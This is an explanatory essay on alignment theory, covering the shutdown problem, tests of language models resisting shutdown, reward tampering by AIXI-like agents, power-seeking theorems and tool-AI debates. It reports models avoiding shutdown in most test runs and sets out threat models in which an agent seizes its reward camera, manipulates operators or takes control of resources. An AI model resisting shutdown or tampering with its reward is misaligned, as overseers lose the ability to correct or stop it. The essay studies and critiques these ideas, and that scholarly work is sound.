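Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem for a system that plans ahead, because being switched off usually stops it from reaching its target. Rewarding the system for being off instead gives it a reason to get itself switched off. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues addressed this difficulty in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. As the philosopher David Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they wanted agents that tolerate or assist attempts to correct them or turn them off, don't deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and keep themselves correctable as they develop.

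Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, works on a narrower version of the problem. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad restates Thornley's 2024 theorem about why this is hard. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Suppose it values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. The chance of a press is 50% if it does nothing, 10% if it interferes, and 90% if it tries to press the button itself. The expected values are 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so it interferes. If shutting down were worth more than carrying on, it would try to press the button. It would have no reason to do either only if the two outcomes were worth exactly the same, and a slight improvement to one of them would break the tie.

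Most of the theorem's six assumptions are standard conditions on rational choice, such as having transitive preferences and planning by working backwards from later choices. The most contested assumption is that the agent judges tampering with the button only by its consequences.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. An agent should lack any preference between outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times, though it can still prefer one outcome to another when shutdown comes at the same time in both. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent, because slightly improving one option doesn't make the agent prefer it. Thornley adds a principle called Timestep Dominance, under which an agent rejects an option if some other option does at least as well whenever shutdown comes, and better for at least one possible time. For example,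 an agent that could pay to guard its shutdown button would decline, because no matter when shutdown came, it would have done better by keeping the money. The proposal depends on resistance using up something the agent values, and on training being able to produce these unusual preferences.

There is some evidence on the training, though only from toy worlds. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Thorstad describes, trained agents to collect coins on a small grid that also contained a button for delaying shutdown. They scored each agent on neutrality, which is highest when every possible length of game is equally likely:

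Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

Here l is the length of the game. The second score, usefulness, is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the game's actual length. The agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a loss. Suppose a short game yields one coin and pressing the delay button makes 100 available. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. A perfectly neutral agent gives up some good reasons to keep running along with the bad ones, so it presses only half the time and averages 50.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score. The number of coins lost can grow without limit, although with two possible lengths the neutral agent always averages at least half of what the ordinary agent gets. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

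Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the theorem suggests. His dog wants to eat something it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. An agent that gives some weight to what people want could do the same, because an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. The pump gives no weight to what people want, so it treats a press of the stop button as just another feature of a future to select against. Thorstad's argument therefore relies on the system's target including some concern for people, which the user's wish lacked. But it requires much less than Yudkowsky's entire morality, since, as Thorstad points out, his dog sometimes disobeys him without being a threat to his life.

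Tests on language models are consistent with both views. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them part-way through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. By Thorstad's account, three of the most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad thinks these results are far too weak to show that a system would resist while doing something catastrophic, since only unfinished maths was at stake. All three models are now old, and one task can't show how general the behaviour is. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test for it on other tasks, by inserting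 a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work.

### Knowing what people want

Both the list of conditions and the button require the user to foresee what could go wrong. Another possible repair is to let something that already understands ordinary wishes, perhaps a language model, judge the futures. The user then wouldn't need to mention explosions or windows.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models had made this part of the problem easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had led people to expect. The task was to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person would. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people intended, even when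 they hadn't literally said it. Barnett's argument depended on people being able to get these judgements just by asking. He expected that they could soon use a successor as an adequate "human value function", but he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Barnett had some evidence that MIRI once thought this would be hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He said the first difficulty was everything Mickey's instructions left out. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

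The usual reply goes back to a 2013 essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In the passage Barnett quotes, Bensinger says that an AI's first target reflects its programmers' imperfect understanding of human values, and that the AI keeps acting on that target long after it has become clever enough to understand those values fully. It can switch to a better target only if someone has programmed that switch correctly too. For the same reason, the route planner gained little from having the children's locations. But Barnett points out that Bensinger's genie pursues its stated target all too faithfully. If so, a better way of stating targets would also have been progress on Bensinger's problem.

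In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that people were misrepresenting the post as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand or predict human values. He wrote that the post was about the complexity of what such a machine has to value, and that its central example wasn't an AI. He had told Barnett in 2023 that getting something into an AI's predictions is a different and much easier task than getting it into its preferences. The pump example supports him here, because the pump has no understanding that could be at fault. It also partly supports Barnett, because the user's only difficulty is stating the wish, and the device carries out whatever future function it receives.

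Barnett replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's post that he accepted the parable and wasn't claiming that alignment as a whole was easy. His narrower point was that a function people can consult turns the task of making an AI care about something complicated into the task of making it care about one particular function. Yudkowsky answered that even a box that judged perfectly wouldn't change the complexity of what has to get into the AI, and that people can connect a function to an AI only through some physical mechanism. If a person presses a button to signal approval, for example, a capable enough AI might drug the person or seize the button. Barnett thought people could keep control of the mechanism, partly because checking a result is usually easier than producing it.

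Other readers disagreed about how useful it is to have a judge on call. One said that dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good would also be a short instruction, yet nobody thinks that solves alignment. Another replied that a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack context, while a language model could be part of the system and share its knowledge. Commenter Vojta Kovarik thought that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, but he was unsure whether they still would under much more optimisation pressure. He said he would revise his view if developers could make models that users can't trick into dropping their guardrails, without relying on extra filters.

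The fire example shows roughly how much that pressure matters. Suppose a judge is right about every rescue but wrongly approves one in every 1,000 harmful futures. If the user adds the judge's approval as a condition, the chance of a harmful result is about one in 10,000 with the mild wish, but the explosion still has a probability of about 91% at the steepest setting. Selecting for the judge's highest rating instead of distance wouldn't necessarily help, since the top-rated future could be one that the judge badly overrates.

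Barnett makes a good case that everyday moral judgement is now easy to consult, and that some people at MIRI once described supplying it as a hard problem. But his examples don't test whether that judgement survives a powerful search for its mistakes. Yudkowsky is right that prediction and preference are different, but this alone doesn't establish that training will fail to produce the right preferences. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a more recent assessment, still expects serious difficulty, but it lowers its author's estimate of the risk that purely predictive training yields an agent instead of a predictor from 5–10% to 1–5%. It says that the main trouble of this sort in practice has come from models taking on misaligned personas.

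## AIXI and optimal policies: what perfect search would do

The harm from an incomplete target or a fallible judge depends on how thoroughly a system searches. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, performs the most thorough search that anyone has defined exactly. It considers every world that a computer program could generate and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it, but its equation shows what a search with no practical limits would do.

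In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) asks which AI problems would remain if computing power were unlimited. Perfect chess would be trivial because a program could follow every line of play to the end, but driving a car would still be hard because nobody has stated the problem exactly. Hutter offers AIXI as a precise statement of the general problem.

### One equation for every world

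In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and its environment returns an observation and a reward. The target is the total reward over the agent's lifetime. If the agent had a correct program for its environment, it could try out every policy (a rule for choosing actions) on that program and keep the best one. Hutter considers this case unremarkable because the hard part is not knowing the environment. AIXI assumes only that some program could generate the environment.

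The equation has two parts. One gives a weight w to each possible sequence of observations and rewards:

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The other uses these weights to choose the action for the current cycle, k:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w

Here a, o and r are the actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q is a candidate world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A program counts towards w only if it outputs exactly that sequence of observations and rewards in response to those actions, so any program that contradicts the agent's past is excluded. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations.

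The second line is easiest to read from right to left. For every possible history up to the final cycle, AIXI finds the best final action. It then finds the best action for the cycle before, assuming it will take the best final action, and works back to the present. The sums average over what the environment might do, and each "max" picks the agent's best action.

### Two buttons

Suppose the agent can press a red button or a green one, and only two programs fit what it has seen so far. Both predict a reward of 4 for red, but their predictions for green differ.

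| Program | Length | Weight | Share of weight | Red pays | Green pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 80% | 4 | 0 |
| B | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 20% | 4 | 10 |

With one press left, red is worth 4 and green is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so AIXI presses red. With three presses left, pressing red every time is worth 12. If AIXI starts with green instead, the result shows which program is right. Under A, it gets 0 from green and then 8 from two presses of red. Under B, it keeps pressing green and gets 30. The expected total is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 30 = 12.4, which is more than 12, so AIXI presses green first. It needs no built-in curiosity to experiment here, because the information is worth more than the reward it gives up.

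The program lengths depend on the choice of machine U, much as the optimisation bits for the schoolyard route depended on the starting measure. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls AIXI only "nearly parameter-free". If another machine made program B ten bits longer, B's share would fall to about one in 4,000, and AIXI would not press the green button unless it had at least 2,731 presses left. An agent that only made predictions would eventually correct a bad starting weight, because the evidence would arrive whatever it predicted. AIXI has to press the button to get the evidence, so it may never correct the weight.

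*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) calls AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent does better in all possible environments. This guarantee is weak. Even an agent that always presses a red button meets it, since some environment rewards only that. Hutter makes the stronger claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but his review *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) supports this with theoretical arguments and partial proofs.

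The Outcome Pump starts from the probability that each future would have had anyway, so under a mild wish the firefighter usually comes. AIXI has a base distribution over worlds but none over its own actions. Favouring simple hypotheses about the world keeps its beliefs reasonable, but it doesn't penalise bizarre plans. AIXI will always blow up the building if doing so has even a slightly higher expected reward than calling the fire brigade.

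### The number on the box

AIXI maximises the reward it receives, and any real reward has to arrive through physical equipment. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes AIXI as eventually degenerating into reward hijacking, which would make it useless for many tasks. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued the point more broadly in the 2022 paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

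He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, software reads the number, and an agent receives it as its reward. The box leaves nothing out of the target, but the agent still has to learn what its reward depends on. All its experience fits both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number the camera films. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the equipment passes on whatever the camera films.

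An agent that has learned that its reward depends on what the camera sees can get the maximum reward forever by controlling the camera's view. Small, visible tampering would be a poor plan, because people would object and switch the agent off. Cohen argues that the best plan is to take control of anything that might interfere, and that the agent would never have enough security. If more energy and equipment could cut the chance of ever losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent would use them, perhaps to build defences against comets. People need some of that energy to grow food, so they would be competing with the agent for it.

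The argument needs six assumptions, and Cohen is explicit about how several of them could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A system trained for a narrow task may do it well without modelling its reward at all |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption |
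| 3. It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis | For a chess program, a world with computers and people in it is far more complicated than a chessboard |
| 4. Testing the hypotheses costs little | For an agent that counts only the next few rewards, a test uses up much of what it cares about |
| 5. Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | Its actions may be too limited to affect the outside world |
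| 6. It can beat less capable opponents whenever winning is possible | Cohen thinks this is fairly clear |

AIXI's method of weighting programs shows how much depends on assumptions 3 and 4. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, so controlling the camera would gain 0.4 per cycle, and a test forfeits one cycle's reward. If the camera hypothesis takes 5 more bits to write down than the box hypothesis, it gets about 3% of the weight. With a million cycles left, the expected gain from testing is about 12,000, so the agent runs the test. With five cycles left, the expected gain is 0.06, which is less than the reward the test would forfeit, so the agent doesn't run it. If the camera hypothesis takes 40 extra bits, as it might for a chess program, the expected gain is less than a millionth of a unit of reward, even over a million cycles.

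One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent examples of tampering during training and labelling them as not counting. Cohen replied that the label also has to reach the agent physically, perhaps through a button. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly longer but fits the examples just as well. He thought many such additions might eventually make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and he wanted people to study the idea.

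Another option is to break assumption 5 on purpose. Cohen and his colleagues have proposed sealing the agent in a room with a human operator, limiting it to text on a screen, and having it maximise only the rewards that arrive before the door opens. It might manipulate the operator into giving it high rewards, but it would gain nothing from events outside after the door opened. A time limit alone is less secure, because an agent that could stop the clock could extend the period in which rewards count.

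Some critics accept that an advanced agent would form good hypotheses about the source of its reward, but dispute the argument's assumption that it would pursue reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward in present-day training methods is a signal that reshapes a network, and that the trained network needn't care about it. A person can know that a drug would feel extremely rewarding and still refuse it. Turner also describes one way an agent could come to value reward. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward may strengthen that thought as well as the taste for pizza, and over time they may come to care about reward itself.

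Cohen gives two replies. The first is that an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can tamper with that source of evidence. The second is that he finds it hard to believe a system could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to. The first reply works for agents that have to learn new goals while in use. It is less convincing for a system whose goals were fixed in training, which can learn new ways of reaching those goals without revising them. This dispute does not arise for AIXI, because its equation makes it pursue reward and the first two assumptions are part of its definition.

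The interviewers also doubted that taking over the world was feasible, since large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen thought an agent that couldn't take over would have little reason to misbehave visibly, because people would switch it off. If he is right, good behaviour in weaker agents is poor evidence of how stronger ones would behave, which makes the argument hard to test before stronger agents exist.

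A richer target wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy still exists. But if the utility function scores only what the agent observes, it gives a forged observation the same score as a genuine one.

### One end state against three

Cohen's agent seeks control to protect its reward. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, agents with many other final goals would behave similarly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists intermediate goals that most agents would find useful, including surviving, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. In an early example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an agent assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the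 whole planet into computers.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) set out to formalise part of this thesis. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

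Suppose an agent can go left, to a single state where it must stay forever, or right, to a junction that leads to any one of three such states. The rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal three times in four. If there were a thousand end states on the right, going right would be optimal 99.9% of the time.

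Their measure of power is roughly the highest reward an agent can get from its current state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single state on the left is worth 0.5 on average, while the junction on the right is worth 0.75 because the agent can choose the best of three.

Turner and colleagues also wanted a result that didn't rely on drawing rewards at random, so they counted rearrangements. Suppose the four rewards are 9, 5, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. The 9 goes on the left in 6 of these, so going right is optimal in the other 18.

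Their main theorem generalises this comparison to an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where swapping some states around would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. The two sets must also share no states with the other outcomes that could be optimal. Under these conditions, whatever the reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make the larger set optimal as make the smaller one optimal. The figure of three in four is specific to the example, and the theorem does not guarantee it in general.

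Being switched off can be modelled as a state the agent cannot leave. If the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, most ways of rearranging the rewards among states make it optimal to avoid being off. In Pac-Man, for example, if a ghost waits on the left, going left leads straight to the "game over" screen, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes would make staying alive optimal, even if the rewards had nothing to do with the game's usual score.

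The agent also has to care about the distant future. If it counts only the next reward, going left and going right in the four-state example are equally likely to be optimal, provided each leads first to one state with a randomly drawn reward. The theorem is about where an agent ends up, so it doesn't show that the agent will gather power on the way. Turner and colleagues give an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

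The counts also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the off state on the left is split into ten states that differ only in where the robot's arm comes to rest, and each has its own random reward, then going left is optimal 10 times in 13. Few people would design a robot whose reward depended on the final position of its arm, but that judgement relies on knowledge of the goals people give to machines, which counting rearrangements doesn't take into account.

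### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. He assigns each possible world a value independently of the others, and the worlds are detailed enough to include the agent's own choices. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π may therefore also dislike taking time off to seize resources.

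Gallow proves that an agent with random desires, making a single choice between two options with different expected consequences, is equally likely to prefer either, so an option to gather resources has no advantage. With three or more options, the agent is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An option's expected value is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averaging evens out extremes. If desires follow a normal distribution, the expected value of an option with one certain result has twice the spread of that of an option with four equally likely results. The certain option is therefore more likely to be the best of the group, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three options, their chances of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%.

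A series of choices produces stronger biases, including one towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose a. Keeping them gives it the better of two possible worlds, while changing them gives it only one. If the values of these three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. It also tends to prefer acts that leave it more choices later, as in the example with three end states.

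Gallow shows that this last bias isn't a bias towards survival. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, the agent has eleven plans, since it can stop in any round or keep playing to the end. Only one plan begins with the safe option, so an agent that is equally likely to adopt any of them starts with roulette 10 times in 11.

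Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Most people could use a billion dollars, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would require giving up too much and would probably fail. An agent that wants only to bring someone milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to improve its own intelligence. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false" and gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligent machines.

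Gallow's result depends on its distribution of goals as much as Turner's does. It treats an agent's values for different worlds as independent, so knowing how much the agent values a world with a million paperclips doesn't help predict how much it values a world with a million and one. The targets that people write usually have more structure. They reward more revenue or less travel time across many situations, and extra resources often help achieve that. Gallow shows that instrumental convergence doesn't follow from rationality alone, but it could still follow from rationality combined with the sorts of goals that developers choose or training produces.

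### From optimal policies to trained systems

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that these theorems are not enough to predict a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing not just that power is useful or that agents will seek some of it, but that they will want it so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Turner and colleagues' results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown fall well short of showing that.

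Thorstad also objects that the theorems rest on almost no assumptions about the people who design the agents. The fact that most rearrangements of a good reward function would be bad doesn't show that designers will choose a bad one, though it gives them a reason to choose carefully. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward and reply that finding one may be difficult, which may be true but can't be established by counting rearrangements.

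The theorems are also about optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends them to what he calls retargetable decision procedures, which need not find the best policy. Changing their settings can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another, as changing the reward redirects many training methods. For a wide range of these procedures, most settings still lead towards the larger sets of outcomes, and the proportion that do so rises with the amount of power at stake.

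This largely answers the objection that real systems aren't optimal, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's point about designers, because engineers don't choose settings at random. It also doesn't establish what a network learns to pursue when developers train it on a given reward. Turner had already come to doubt that maximising was the right design. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he called it an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from a powerful AI, because the agent surveys every outcome it could bring about and picks the one a rule ranks highest. Arguments about systems that only write plans use the same kind of counting, but there it needs separate assumptions about how the plans arise.

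### An agent outside its world

AIXI is even further from real systems than an optimal policy in a small maze. Computing its equation requires knowing what every program would output, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Hutter's substitute, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. He designed it to be at least as effective, by his own measure, as any other agent within the same limits, but its computing time is on the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, about the length of a 125-character sentence, 2^l is roughly 10^301. Practical planners use one or a few learned world models instead of searching through all programs.

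AIXI also treats the agent as separate from its environment, a problem that more computing power wouldn't remove. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), accept that under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But it interacts with its environment like someone playing a video game, through a fixed set of controls and a screen. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it can't model it completely, and it is made of ordinary parts that it or anyone else can change.

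AIXI can't represent a world that contains an exact copy of itself, because it considers only worlds that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the same problem arises when two such agents meet. Each agent's environment contains the other, so it falls outside the set of worlds the agent considers, and guarantees that assume the true world is in that set no longer apply. The paper develops a framework in which agents consider environments containing agents like themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits this work with addressing both problems, and still regards AIXI's general framework as the best available understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, although the theory hasn't driven most recent progress in AI.

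Cohen's argument mostly holds despite this objection. The agent needs to represent the box, the camera and the people who might interfere, all of which are in the outside world. It doesn't need an exact model of itself, because "rewards stop after someone cuts this cable" is a hypothesis about the environment.

Whether AIXI would avoid its own destruction is less clear. Some candidate programs stop producing output part-way through, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines what happens if the resulting loss of probability counts as a chance of death. If death is worth 0, the agent has a reason to avoid dying when every future reward is positive, but dying is its best option when every future reward is negative.

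### The best program for a real machine

Russell and Subramanian, whose perfectly rational agent appeared earlier with the route planner, proposed a standard that a real machine could meet. Instead of asking for the best action, they ask for the best program:

best program = arg max(p) V(p, M, E), over every program p that machine M can run

Here V is the expected value of what happens when machine M runs program p in environment E. An agent that runs the program with the highest V is bounded-optimal. Time spent thinking counts against a program whenever the environment changes in the meantime. One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters by address. Suppose a letter arrives every two seconds, and the machine rejects any letter it hasn't read before the next one arrives. A program that takes three seconds and reads 99% of addresses correctly would sort nothing, so a program that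 takes one second and reads 80% correctly is far better.

A bounded-optimal program may not search among futures. If a few fixed rules do well enough, they may beat a planner that takes longer to decide. An agent following such rules might tamper with its reward by accident, but it wouldn't work out how to do so from a hypothesis about the camera. Limited hardware therefore weakens the prediction that every capable system will behave like AIXI. It also makes the danger a matter of degree, since a faster machine can run programs that find plans a slower machine would miss.

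Several conclusions hold even without perfect search. A long-term planner that pursues its reward signal has a reason to control that signal if it can do so safely and with little effort. An agent that plans far ahead also has a reason to avoid being switched off under many goals, though how many depends on the distribution of goals. Neither result shows that training will produce such an agent, or that the agent would harm people to gain power. Bounded optimality also leaves the target unchanged, so the best navigation program for a cheap phone may still choose the route through the schoolyard.

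## Machines that only output plans or forecasts

Many people have hoped to make advanced AI safe by having it propose plans or answer questions while people decide what to do. A navigation app works this way. It may rank the schoolyard route first, but a driver who knows about the school can take the canal road instead.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for such machines in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. He described an agent as a system that works out which action would maximise some quantity and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but shows the user the action, its likely results and some alternatives that also score well. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but is not designed to make him follow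 them. He expected that even a very general AI could work this way and would be much safer than an agent.

Yudkowsky replied the following month that only a few things about a route matter to most drivers, and nearly all of them fit on a map. A plan to cure cancer could have millions of consequences, so the system would have to choose which ones to show, and leaving a harm out of that summary would be as dangerous as leaving it out of the target. To choose well, the system would need information about which consequences people care about, the same information that the Outcome Pump's user failed to write down.

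Experience with navigation apps supports both men. Drivers do overrule their apps, and the software doesn't stop them. The drivers whom the apps sent down Hall Lane in Newtown were also free to refuse, but being able to refuse a route helps only those who can see what is wrong with it in time.

### Plans on paper

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the question again in two long online conversations. Ngo asked about a system that could plan much better than any person but only wrote down its plans for people to read.

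Yudkowsky asked how the system would select its plans. If it designed a molecular machine, a laboratory would make the same molecule whether the system sent the DNA sequence itself or a person retyped it into an email. In his view, as with the Outcome Pump, a strong search for paths to an outcome is dangerous no matter who or what carries out the plan. He compared asking for a planner that doesn't select plans by their consequences to asking for "nonwet water", since a plan is a path to some outcome.

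Ngo then described a narrower design, which takes an imaginary situation and a goal and outputs a plan that would work in that situation. Such a planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that this design made sense and would be noticeably less dangerous, but he doubted that ordinary training would produce it. He also pointed out that a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imaginary situation might do the same to its real readers. Anyone could also make the planner as dangerous as an agent, without changing anything inside it, by describing the real world to it as the situation.

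Ngo wondered whether training could shrink the part of a plan that works against its readers, perhaps by allowing only a short outline. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a program that safely printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He argued that the danger comes from the work needed to find a plan that people couldn't have come up with themselves. Limiting manipulation to 1% of a system's effort would not be enough, he said, because a system designing nanotechnology that spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators would still be lethal.

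That November, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed his summary of the debate with Yudkowsky. Shah thought that leaving the execution to people did help, because a written plan could cause a catastrophe only if it was complicated enough that the people carrying it out didn't notice where it was leading. Causing a disaster this way would take a more capable system than causing one directly, and Shah thought AI might do enough to make the world safer before any system became that capable. Yudkowsky answered that it was no significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough to save the world in human hands. He thought weaker plans would be harmless, but that an AI limited to them would be no more useful than a rock. His example of a powerful plan was megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no person could check.

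Yudkowsky and Shah were setting different standards for usefulness. Yudkowsky was looking for what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Someone who wants a better antibiotic can accept plans simple enough to check, and Shah's margin is valuable to them.

### Ranking every cure

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a fictionalised dialogue between its author and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, prompted by Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversations. Wentworth's character imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans don't work. Most of those that might work involve acquiring resources, as instrumental convergence would suggest. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and a plan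 can work without respecting them.

At this point in the story, nobody has acted or even chosen a plan. Wentworth's character thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people are wrong to locate it in the AI that decides and acts. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, faces the same difficulty when someone asks it for a cure.

The author's character suggests reading the plans and throwing out the bad ones. But readers might not recognise a bad plan, and they might have to read an enormous number to find a good one. Wentworth's character says that the number of possible plans is exponentially large, while people picture asking for 100 and finding about half of them reasonable. Training the oracle to give only reasonable-seeming plans might favour plans with hidden faults.

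This argument combines two ways of selecting plans. Taking the top plan on the list is maximising, but a claim about most of the plans that work is about conditioning, which requires a base distribution. The dialogue refers only to "the space of all possible plans", which doesn't determine how much weight each plan gets. Wentworth's character says that human values take many bits to specify, but the number of bits depends on the language. In a language fitted to what medical researchers write, a plan for a clinical trial with consenting patients takes fewer bits to describe than a plan to seize every hospital.

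Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose every plan is either careful or ruthless, and ruthless plans work 60% of the time.

| Where the plans come from | How often careful plans work | Ruthless share of the plans that work |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' proposals, 1 in 100,000 of them ruthless | 1 in 20 | 0.01% |
| Researchers' proposals, 1 in 100,000 of them ruthless | 1 in 10 million | 98% |
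| All describable plans counted equally, 999 in 1,000 of them ruthless | 1 in 20 | 99.99% |

If every describable plan counts equally, most successful plans are ruthless, as in the dialogue, almost regardless of the task. If we start from researchers' proposals instead, most successful plans are careful for a task that researchers can sometimes do, but most are still ruthless for a task where careful plans almost never work. With these numbers, ruthless plans outnumber careful ones among the successes once careful plans work less than about once in 167,000 attempts.

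The strength of the search also matters. Suppose careful plans work 1 time in 20, one proposal in 100,000 is ruthless, and a user collects researchers' proposals and picks the one most likely to succeed. Among 100 proposals, the chance that any is ruthless is only about one in 1,000. A million proposals would include about ten ruthless ones on average, so the user would almost certainly pick a ruthless plan. The plan-ranking argument is therefore strong against a system that searches very widely for whatever scores best, but weak if the system only offers a few proposals like those people already make.

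The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, describes how a written plan could turn into an agent. A user asks a language model how to get a great many paperclips quickly. The model has no aims and only produces text. An ordinary answer might suggest some suppliers, but a more effective one is a short program that repeatedly queries the model for the next step and carries it out. If the user runs the program, the result is an agent, even though nobody set out to build one. The title means that the danger comes from optimality, and agents are just the means by which it causes harm.

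The story requires a model that answers with what would work best, which may differ from what a person would typically write, and a user who runs the program without thinking hard about it. The second condition is easy to meet, since developers now write such loops on purpose.

### Ngo's nine tasks

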